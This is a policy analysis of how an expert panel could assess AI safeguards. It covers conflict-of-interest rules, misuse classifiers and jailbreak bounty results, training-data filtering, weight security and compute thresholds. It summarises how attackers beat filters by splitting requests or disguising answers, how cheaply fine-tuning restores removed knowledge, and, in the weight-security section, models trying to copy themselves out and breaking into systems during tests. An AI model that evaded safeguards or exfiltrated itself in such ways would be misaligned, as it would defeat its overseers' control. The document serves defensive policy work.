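The ozone rules are usually defended on the grounds that a panel without experts who have a stake in the outcome would know too little. Switzerland made this argument in 2006, and the biodiversity convention accepts it in its own procedure. Under that procedure, officials may appoint an expert with a potential conflict if the group cannot otherwise get the full range of expertise. The group must then have a balance of such interests, and details of the potential conflict must be available to its members and, on request, to the public. The expert must also promise to be objective or to step aside.

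Officials do not always need this exception. When two nominees for a group on genetic data declared interests that looked like potential conflicts, the convention did not select them. In another group, members with potential conflicts stayed out of particular discussions and took part in the rest. The second example suggests that officials can often deal with a conflict without losing the expert, although neither group was judging products worth billions of dollars.

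The need for expertise is a much stronger argument against banning company employees than for leaving declarations unchecked and recusals secret, because publishing a member's declaration does not deprive the panel of their knowledge. Stricter disclosure could deter a few people who want to keep their shareholdings private. An AI panel could limit that harm by publishing broad ranges instead of exact amounts.

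### The UN and EU panels on AI

Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI must disclose conflicts of interest, but there are few visible procedures to support this requirement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, a plenary of all member governments decides on the conflict-of-interest policy in the climate and biodiversity panels. The UN's AI panel has no such plenary to fill the gaps in its founding resolution.

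The first public dispute came before the panel had met. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Such a conflict would be hard to judge even under the ozone rules. They require experts to disclose any advice they give governments and forbid them to take instructions, but being nominated by a government is not a conflict in itself.

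Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's first report contained no declarations of its members' interests. It named the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but left out how much each gave and on what conditions. The critics stress that these omissions are not evidence of improper influence. They want the panel to publish a declaration for each member and to set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to be an opponent of the project.

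The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. For AI, the European Medicines Agency's approach seems best, because so many of the people with relevant expertise work at a few companies that outsiders already distrust.

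The EU has a separate scientific panel under its AI Act, which advises on matters such as which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) invited applications, and in June 2026 it announced that it had recruited 60 experts. Article 68 of the Act requires them to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so a developer's engineer could not join. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, each expert must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models, must manage and prevent conflicts.

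| | Ozone technology panel | UN panel on AI | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can company employees serve? | Yes | Yes | Not if they work for an AI provider |
| Can the public see declarations? | Yes, on the Secretariat's website | None in the first report | Yes |
| Who handles conflicts? | Chairs and fellow experts | No procedure in the founding resolution | AI Office |

The EU can do without developers' staff on its panel more easily than an international feasibility panel could, because the EU panel advises a regulator that can demand documents from developers. An international panel would probably have no such power and would depend on what its members know. It could still follow the EU's practice of having someone other than the experts manage conflicts of interest, provided that this person does not answer to a government with a large AI industry.

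### Three invented cases

Suppose an AI panel adopted the ozone rules and only replaced the chemicals with AI models and safeguards. Governments ask it whether all leading developers could install a monitor by January 2028 that detects when a user splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, and what this would cost. Three members of the working group have interests to declare.

#### An engineer with unvested shares

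The first member builds such monitors at a leading developer. Her employer has promised her shares, but she will lose half of them if she leaves within two years.

She must disclose her job, but it does not exclude her from the panel. The shares are harder to judge, but a reasonable person would probably treat all of them as a current interest, including the unvested half. Her employer could argue that the unvested half is a possible future interest, which the rules ignore. But she already has a contract that will give her those shares if she stays, so her interest is at least as definite as a pending job application, which the rules count.

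Whether her unvested shares amount to a conflict depends on how much she stands to gain, and the ozone rules set no threshold. If the shares are worth a few weeks' pay, she could take part fully. If they are worth more than her house, and an early deadline would delay her company's next model, the panel should at least keep her out of the decision on the date. The owner of ordinary shares could solve the problem by selling them, but she can't sell hers until they vest.

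If she joined the discussion but not the decision, the panel could draw on her knowledge, but she could still influence the date. The panel works by consensus, and the discussion has usually settled the date before members formally agree on it. It would be safer to have her explain how the monitor works, answer questions, and then leave while the others estimate the date.

If a confidentiality agreement stops her from describing the project she works on, she must say so and stay out of the topic. But that rule covers only her interests. She could disclose her job and shares in full, yet say nothing in the meeting about her company having finished the same monitor last month. The code requires her to act in good faith, but it does not clearly require her to share that information.

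#### An evaluator paid by developers

The second member runs a small company that tests models for dangerous abilities. Two developers provide most of its income.

He has to disclose his position in the company, and probably the two clients, since the list includes consultancies for any organisation with an interest in the work. It is less clear what he must disclose if the clients pay his company and he draws only a fixed salary. The safest reading is that he should name them anyway, because losing either one could close the company.

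He may want to please his clients by supporting a late deadline, but he would get more work if the panel found that every monitor needs outside testing. The rules don't cover opposing interests that partly cancel out, and a reasonable person might doubt that his do. He could probably help judge how well monitors catch split requests, but he should not help estimate the cost of testing them or assess a client's own system. He must also not present his clients' case to the panel, because the code forbids members to represent any outside interest before it.

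If an evaluator's confidential contracts forbid him to name his clients, he must withhold the information and leave the topic. He may not even be able to answer questions about it, because the rule that allows this refers to members the panel has recused for a conflict, and he would be absent for a different reason. Before appointing evaluators, a panel should therefore ask developers to let the evaluators disclose who pays them.

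The ozone rules treat the possibility that he will bid for a developer's next contract as speculation, but a bid he has already submitted resembles a pending job application, and he should disclose it. A company in this business may have bids out for much of the year, so the 30-day limit for reporting changes could be too long for a panel that has to answer in 90 days.

#### An academic with donated computing

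The third member is a professor who studies how users get around safety filters. A cloud company that sells access to several developers' models lets her laboratory use its computers for free.

The rules may be harsher on her than on the engineer, even though she has no shares or job in the industry and looks like the most independent of the three. The code forbids members to accept "significant gifts" from organisations that are likely to have dealings with the panel, and the cloud company may well send it evidence. Another clause allows transfers of economic benefit under an enforceable contract, which protects the engineer's salary and shares. A written agreement between the company and the university might protect the computing too, but the ban on gifts has no such exception.

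It is also unclear whether she has to disclose the donation. The list mentions grants, and free computing serves the same purpose as a grant, but it is not money and it goes to her laboratory. Since the list gives only examples, she should disclose it. She should also say whether the company can withdraw the computing at will, because a professor whose experiments could stop next month is more dependent on the company than one whose computing is guaranteed for three years.

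If the panel treats the donation as a research grant, she could probably take full part in judging whether the monitor works. But the panel might ask her to stay out of the cost estimate. A monitor that reads every conversation needs a lot of computing, so a strict requirement could bring the cloud company more business or make the models it sells more expensive. Many academics cannot study large models without this kind of help, so an AI version of the rules should list donated computing and free model access by name and treat them as research funding instead of gifts.

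## Judging AI safeguards

Even a panel with no conflicts of interest would find an AI safeguard harder to judge than a CFC substitute, because people may look for new ways around the safeguard once it is in place. Once a factory had switched to another chemical, its new refrigerators released no CFCs, and engineers could test whether they still kept food cold.

People who want to misuse an AI model look for ways around its safeguards. A safeguard makes them less likely to succeed, but its effect is hard to measure and shrinks as they learn. A filter that stops 95 of 100 attempts in a test may stop far fewer a month later, once somebody has shared a method that works. Even if the filter kept stopping 95 of every 100 attempts, nobody could calculate how many attacks it prevented without knowing how many people will try and how soon they give up.

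### Feasible and effective

A panel should therefore report feasibility and effectiveness separately. The feasibility finding would cover whether developers can install a safeguard by a certain date, what that costs and how much it interferes with ordinary use. The effectiveness finding, which will usually go out of date first, would cover how much skill, time and money an attacker needs to get past the safeguard. It would also give the date of the tests and name the testers.

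Both findings have to apply to the same version of the safeguard. Otherwise, a developer could make almost any safeguard look good by taking each figure from a different version. For example, it could report that a filter is perfectly effective, based on a version that blocks every answer, and free, based on a version that blocks nothing.

Dividing the question by use, as the ozone committees did, also helps. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and let customers use it over the internet, while others release the weights for anyone to download. Every developer also has to store the weights somewhere, and a thief might reach them there. These three situations call for different measures, but a panel can ask the same questions about each: which measures are available now, how much extra computation they take, how much usefulness the model loses, who can carry them out, and what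 remains unproven.

### Misuse filters on hosted models

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built for its Claude models. Engineers first write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the rules allow the model to explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, including translations, paraphrases and known tricks for evading safeguards. Anthropic uses these examples to train two smaller models. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as it is being written and can stop it before it finishes.

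Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous subject. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got the model to answer all ten target questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though some extracted part of the harmful information.

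But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of extra computation, according to Anthropic's own public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The researchers then trained an improved version, which added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests it blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused 14 per cent.

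The 3,000 hours of attacks and the 23.7 per cent therefore belong to different filters, and a negotiator who quoted them together would wrongly imply that they both describe the same one.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described three successors. Attackers had beaten the older design by splitting up a request or disguising the answer, so that neither looked dangerous alone. The researchers replaced the two filters with one that reads the request and the answer together, which worked better but cost 50% more. To save money, they then had a smaller filter check every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to the larger filter.

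The first check in the final design is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal values while it writes. The probe multiplies each value by a fixed number, adds up the results and turns the total into a score. It needs little extra computation because the model has already calculated those values. In the researchers' example, a probe takes about 377,000 FLOP for each token (a word or part of a word), while a separate filter model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of real traffic to a larger filter, and the final score for those conversations combined the scores from both, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

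| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The table gives computation relative to the older filter, so "3.5" means 3.5 per cent of the computation that filter added, not 3.5 per cent of the model's. If the older filter added 23.7 per cent to the model's computation, the new one would add about 0.8 per cent. This check is rough because the figures come from different models, but it fits the estimate of about 1 per cent in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The computation added by filtering thus fell from about 24 per cent of the model's to about 1 per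 cent in roughly a year.

Much of the saving in computing power came from running the larger filter less often. Some came from ordinary engineering, since an updated version of that filter needed only a third of the computing power. Anyone who judged feasibility from the first paper alone would have overestimated the computing power required more than twentyfold. Rand's researchers might have made a similar mistake if they had priced CFC substitutes from the first laboratory samples.

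The 1 per cent figure applies to Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same filter would add proportionally more to a small, cheap model, so a panel should not assume that the figure holds for every developer.

#### Wrongful refusals

Anthropic's summary reports that the refusal rate fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic. From that baseline, the rate fell by about a third. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one. The choice of baseline affects the cost comparison much less.

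A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is one exchange in 2,000, so a service that handled 100 million exchanges a day would refuse 50,000 of them. Some of those refusals would be justified because the users had bad intentions. The harm from wrongful refusals would fall unevenly, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. A chemist could find the model much less useful even if most customers noticed no change.

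#### How much protection the filters give

The evidence that the new filter protects better is weaker than the evidence that it costs less. Attackers found one serious weakness in the new filter in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. If the new filter were no better than the old one, attackers would be expected to find three or four weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they weren't, but it shows how much the comparison depends on a very small count.

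The paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final design or for the third design in the table. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find one for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A panel should therefore ask who did the testing as well as how many hours it took.

#### Other developers

Companies other than Anthropic can do this too. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running AI models, reviews how the leading developers screen their traffic. Google DeepMind's probe passes about 8 per cent of traffic to a larger model. Together they do better than the larger model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The hardest part was making a probe that worked on short texts also work on long ones. OpenAI uses small, fast filters to decide what a slower one should examine, and sometimes runs the slower check in the background so users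 don't have to wait.

The basic method is also old. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a first check that needed little computation rejected most candidates. A smaller developer could copy the method from published papers or use the filter model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, although that model needs a lot of time and computation.

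The Anthropic tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A filter against hacking may be harder to build, because people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

### Anthropic's release pause

The strongest evidence against the feasibility of misuse filters comes from Anthropic, which published these results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

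Less than a year earlier, Anthropic's researchers had called their filter "production-grade". Both statements can be true, because a more capable model can do more harm each time somebody gets past the filter. The developer then needs a better filter just to keep the risk from rising. In the ozone case, by contrast, a CFC-free refrigerator remained adequate after newer refrigerators came out.

Amodei doesn't say in that sentence which kind of misuse the filters handled badly, or how far they fell short. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues for laws that would slow the development of the most advanced AI, so admitting that safeguards are behind supports his case. But the pause delays products that Anthropic wants to sell, which makes the admission more believable than it would be if the company had nothing to lose.

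Other researchers are pessimistic too. Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford wrote in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that even the leading developers' filters "fall to cheap-to-find jailbreaks". The central warning in the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. That warning concerns safeguards in general and gives negotiators no date or cost for any one of them, but it is consistent with what Anthropic has since found.

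Governments should tell the panel whether a proposed rule would require developers to install a filter by a set date or to hold a model back until its filter passes a specified test. The first may be feasible even if the filter is poor. The second is feasible for any developer that can bear the lost sales, but nobody knows when the model would come out. If governments don't specify which they mean, the two sides may argue about different rules. A company that opposes a rule on filters could reasonably point out that even Anthropic hasn't managed to make its own good enough, and a supporter could reply that Anthropic has shown a developer can hold a model back until the filter is ready.

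The panel could also ask Anthropic, in confidence, what standard it used and how its filters scored. If other developers' filters scored about the same on the same test, the problem would be the technology. If their filters did much better, Anthropic could probably learn from those developers.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A filter adds little safety to a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can run the model without it. Training the model to refuse does not help much either, since a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts) can usually undo it. Some researchers have therefore tried to stop models from learning dangerous material.

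In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Before training, they searched the documents for words associated with biological threats and kept every document with at most one such word, which was more than 90 per cent of them. In the full version of the process, they then used a small language model to choose which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

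The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific papers. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the knowledge.

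These results sound less impressive when the cost of an attack is given in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single advanced chip, or roughly $50. They add that the attacker would need a suitable set of texts and some skill in machine learning, which not everyone has. Even so, "10,000 steps" would probably reassure a minister much more than "$50". A panel should report the money, skill and materials needed to defeat a safeguard, as well as the technical units.

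Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on models that predict the properties of proteins. They removed virus proteins from the training data. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed as good at other tasks. But most of the decline was on a single family of viruses, and performance on some others hardly changed. Fine-tuning that cost $47 to $79 restored the lost performance.

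*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may be able to recover harmful abilities in biological models even when the data has been filtered.

The evidence on larger models is more encouraging. Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. Both methods worked better as the models grew, and in the protein experiments the filtering was also harder to undo in larger models. If these trends continue, which nobody has shown, filtering could be a stronger safeguard for leading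 models than for the small ones that researchers can afford to train.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model to be bad at medical text while it was learning everything else. Restoring the lost ability took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning as it did after filtering alone. As a very rough guide, a twentyfold increase would turn a $50 attack into a $1,000 one, which might put off a teenager but not an organised group. The result comes from a model with only 1 billion parameters and has not yet been shown to hold for dangerous knowledge.

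Fine-tuning experiments miss another weakness of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if the user supplied it, for instance through a search tool. They argue that the model adds less to the danger in this case, because a person with the search tool could have found the information anyway. Another safeguard, applied after training, reduced the problem, but none of their defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

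Only the developer that trains a model from the start can filter its training data, and it has to decide to do so before training begins. Most leading developers already do some basic filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. The developers' engineers know these details, so a panel with members from industry could fill this gap without new research.

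Removing knowledge from a model seems to make it only slightly less useful for most people, but could make it much less useful for a few, such as a vaccine researcher who may need exactly what the developer took out. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a separate database of the missing material. That would not work for a model that anyone can download, unless somebody else ran the database and checked who was using it.

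Filtering training data is feasible now, at low cost, but anyone with the right texts can undo the protection by fine-tuning the model for a modest sum. A government might still want the measure, because many people who would type a dangerous question will not fine-tune a model. But it should not assume that a filtered model will permanently lack the dangerous ability.

### Protecting model weights from theft

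A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model can also run it without the developer's filters. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote a report on such theft for RAND, the institute behind the 1979 CFC study. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state agencies. The report also defines five security levels and suggests defences that would roughly achieve each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

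Levels like these handle adaptive attackers better than a success rate does, because each is defined by whom the defence should stop. A panel could describe misuse filters in the same way, for example by saying that a filter would keep out a curious student indefinitely but a skilled team for only a few weeks.

The highest level, Security Level 5, is the hardest to judge. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would sit in an inner zone of a network with no outside connections, and each zone would occupy a single building. A physical limit on the speed of outgoing data would prevent theft even if other defences failed. If the weights took up a terabyte, for instance, and the line carried one megabit a second, copying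 them would take about three months.

The draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on work that has to start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to change their designs. Today's commercial AI chips fall short of this level because some depend on another processor to keep their memory private, and their makers do not claim to protect them against physical attack.

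Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect data that an enemy has tampered with, and whether developers can secure the long-distance links between sites. If developers can't secure those links, they may have to carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

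RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sounds much more optimistic. It concludes that a Security Level 5 data centre is possible today with proven technology, but this applies to a centre that runs finished models. Such a centre would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials.

The two documents contradict each other only if "Security Level 5", the highest level of security, is assumed to become feasible for every use at the same time. A government ministry that wants to run a finished model for a few hundred officials could reach it now. A developer training its next model probably could not before 2028. A public chatbot with millions of users may take longer than either because it needs a wide connection to the internet. The ozone experts likewise gave different dates for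 foam and refrigeration.

The main burdens are probably buildings, special hardware, staff and delay, rather than computation. In the same essay that described the release pause, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main reasons were to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A panel could ask him how much of that time was spent on security and which security level Anthropic reached as a result.

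Small developers could hardly afford Security Level 5, and most would not need it. Even large ones may need public help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort in the United States, which suggests he does not expect companies to reach that level quickly by themselves.

The task force is also the closest thing in AI to one of the ozone treaty's options committees. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from leading developers, government specialists and data centre operators. Executives advise it separately. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI are among the contributors, though this doesn't mean they endorse the draft. An international panel could recruit some of these people, along with outsiders to check their claims.

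Two dangers remain even if nobody can steal the weights. First, a model could try to copy itself out, and the draft does not yet contain defences aimed specifically at this. That gap looks more serious after the 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests. Second, rivals could build a similar model from stolen know-how. In another report, RAND points out that developers can keep weights in one secure place, but their methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

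### Comparing the three measures

| | Misuse filter on a hosted model | Filtered training data for an open model | Security Level 5 for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available now | Yes, at several leading developers | Yes, but published tests cover fairly small models | For running some finished models; 2028–29 is the target for training |
| Extra computation | About 1% for a large model with the newest design; about 24% with the 2025 design | Less than 1% of training | Probably minor beside buildings, hardware and delay |
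| Lost usefulness | About one exchange in 2,000 refused, probably more in science | Little outside the removed subject | Few connections, fixed software, slower research |
| Who can do it | Developers that run their own models | Only the developer that trains the model | Rich developers, perhaps with government help |
| What is unproven | Whether filters are good enough for more capable models | Whether the protection can last | Staff vetting, chips and links between sites |

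The measures also depend on one another. The panel can find misuse filters feasible only if it assumes that the model's weights stay secret, so it should state the level of security it has assumed. If a developer later releases the weights, the finding no longer applies.

### A model finding

The finding below is invented and covers only misuse filters. It follows the six-part estimate that the ozone experts' work suggests and adds a separate statement on effectiveness. The lower cost is Anthropic's figure for a large model, and the higher is roughly the cost of its 2025 design. The later deadline gives smaller developers about a year because Anthropic took about that long to go from its first published design to the cheaper one.

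> Developers that run their own models for customers could screen every text exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the largest by July 2027 and the others by January 2028. Screening would add 1 to 25 per cent to the computation needed to run a model. Developers would pay for this and probably pass some of the cost on to customers. They would refuse between one exchange in 2,000 and one in 250, and chemists and biologists would meet more refusals than other users. We assume that the models are no more capable than those on sale in December 2026, that nobody steals their weights, and that outside testers check each filter twice a year. The finding does not cover models that anyone can download. We cannot say how many attacks the filters would prevent. In one published test of a leading filter, paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 1,700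 hours. Better-equipped attackers would probably find more. Four of our 20 members disagree about the dates, noting that a leading developer paused general release in November 2026 because its filters were not good enough for more capable models. Two expect adequate filters for such models no earlier than 2029, and the other two think nobody can give a date. This estimate expires on 30 June 2027. We will reopen it sooner if someone finds a method that gets past several developers' filters.

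## Judging compute thresholds

A rule that requires misuse filters or heavily guarded data centres also has to specify which developers it covers. Nobody has enough testers to check every new model and regulate only the dangerous ones, but a compute threshold is an easy first screen. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a regulator can identify in advance which models deserve a closer look.

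Because a compute threshold can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones, it determines only which developers have further duties. Its feasibility depends on whether developers can count their computation, whether an outsider can check the count, whether the threshold still covers the models governments meant it to cover, and whether governments can change it quickly enough.

### The thresholds now in law

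The EU has not changed its compute threshold since it passed the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure as California. Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

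| Law | Line | What follows for a developer above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer has duties on transparency and incident reporting, with more for companies whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. |
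| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Above $500 million in revenue, it must also publish a safety framework and follow it. |

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can challenge the EU's presumption by arguing, with evidence such as test scores, that its model is not among the most advanced. It has to comply with the duties while the Commission considers the argument. Having safeguards doesn't exempt it, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

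### Counting one model

For most large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

> training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) make a prediction, and about four calculate how to adjust the parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just above the EU's threshold and far below California's.

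Most developers also train the model on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. They may keep training the model after release. The table adds these stages to the same model, with invented but plausible amounts. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6.

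| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| A model with a trillion parameters writes 20 trillion tokens of synthetic data, of which the developer keeps 2 trillion | 2 × 1 trillion × 20 trillion | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning on 10 trillion tokens of attempts | (2 + 6) × 200 billion × 10 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
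| Further training after release on 30 trillion tokens | 6 × 200 billion × 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | | 10.4 × 10²⁵ |

The total is slightly above 10²⁶ if the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. The laws in California and New York both include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but neither definition mentions generating data. Without that compute, the total is 6.4 × 10²⁵ and the developer has no duties under either law.

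The EU's guidelines require a developer to include the computation used to generate synthetic data, even for text it discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. Suppose the developer had built a model half the size, with an original training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating private synthetic data could push the model over the EU's threshold, while downloading the same data from a public website would add nothing to the total, even though the model would learn the same things from it. The Commission exempts public data because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic text from anything else on the internet.

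The annex on counting does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but its general rule is to include all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, which would cover both the attempts and the learning. It leaves out the training of reward models, the separate models that often score the attempts. It also leaves out safety testing, which is sensible because a developer should not get closer to the threshold by testing more.

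Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is harder to classify. The annex excludes the computation that trained the larger model. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that a smaller version still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one did. The guidelines give some support to both readings, because another passage treats everything a developer later makes from its original training run as the same model. New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition has no such clause.

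The answer can also depend on who does the work. If a second company carried out the last stage in the table, it would use 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model that had already taken 6.8 × 10²⁵. In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original took, so the second company would have duties there. In New York, probably neither company would have duties, even though the finished model would have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total. A "frontier developer" there must itself have used more than that amount.

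The one-third rule is generous, and the Commission itself expected few modifications to reach the limit at first.

### How accurate the developer's count is

Estimating training computation is already feasible for any company large enough to come near these thresholds. The guidelines call it "reasonably straightforward", and the figure need only be within 30 per cent, in the developer's own best judgement. A developer must make the estimate before its main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

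A 30 per cent error matters for a model near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If a developer reports 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁵. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ may have crossed the threshold without having to notify anyone. Governments could close most of this gap by asking for a short notice from any developer whose estimate exceeds about 7.7 × 10²⁴, since a true figure 30 per cent above that would reach the threshold.

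Developers may also count by hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. One example in the guidelines uses a common Nvidia chip with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes that training reaches half of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take 28 days to train the 200-billion-parameter model. If they reached only 40 per cent over the same 28 days, the total would be 0.96 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the EU's threshold. The share is hard for an outsider to guess, so a developer with a reason to stay below the threshold could choose a low one.

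The EU's law has a smaller gap in its wording. It mentions only floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a movable decimal point, while California and New York count "integer or floating-point operations". *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advised the EU to say "operations" instead. Otherwise, a developer that found a way to train mostly with whole numbers could argue that its count was close to zero.

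The ozone treaty avoided most such arguments by putting its counting rules in the treaty itself, including a formula for consumption and a weight for each chemical. The EU's counting rules are in guidelines that do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The advantage of guidelines is that the Commission can rewrite them quickly when training methods change. An AI treaty could avoid some of the arguments and keep some of that speed by fixing the principle in its text and letting a technical panel maintain the list of what counts.

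### Checking the count from outside

Regulators mostly have to trust what developers report about their training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the existing rules and found no independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate, that a developer has disclosed all its training runs, or that nobody has split up the work to stay below the threshold.

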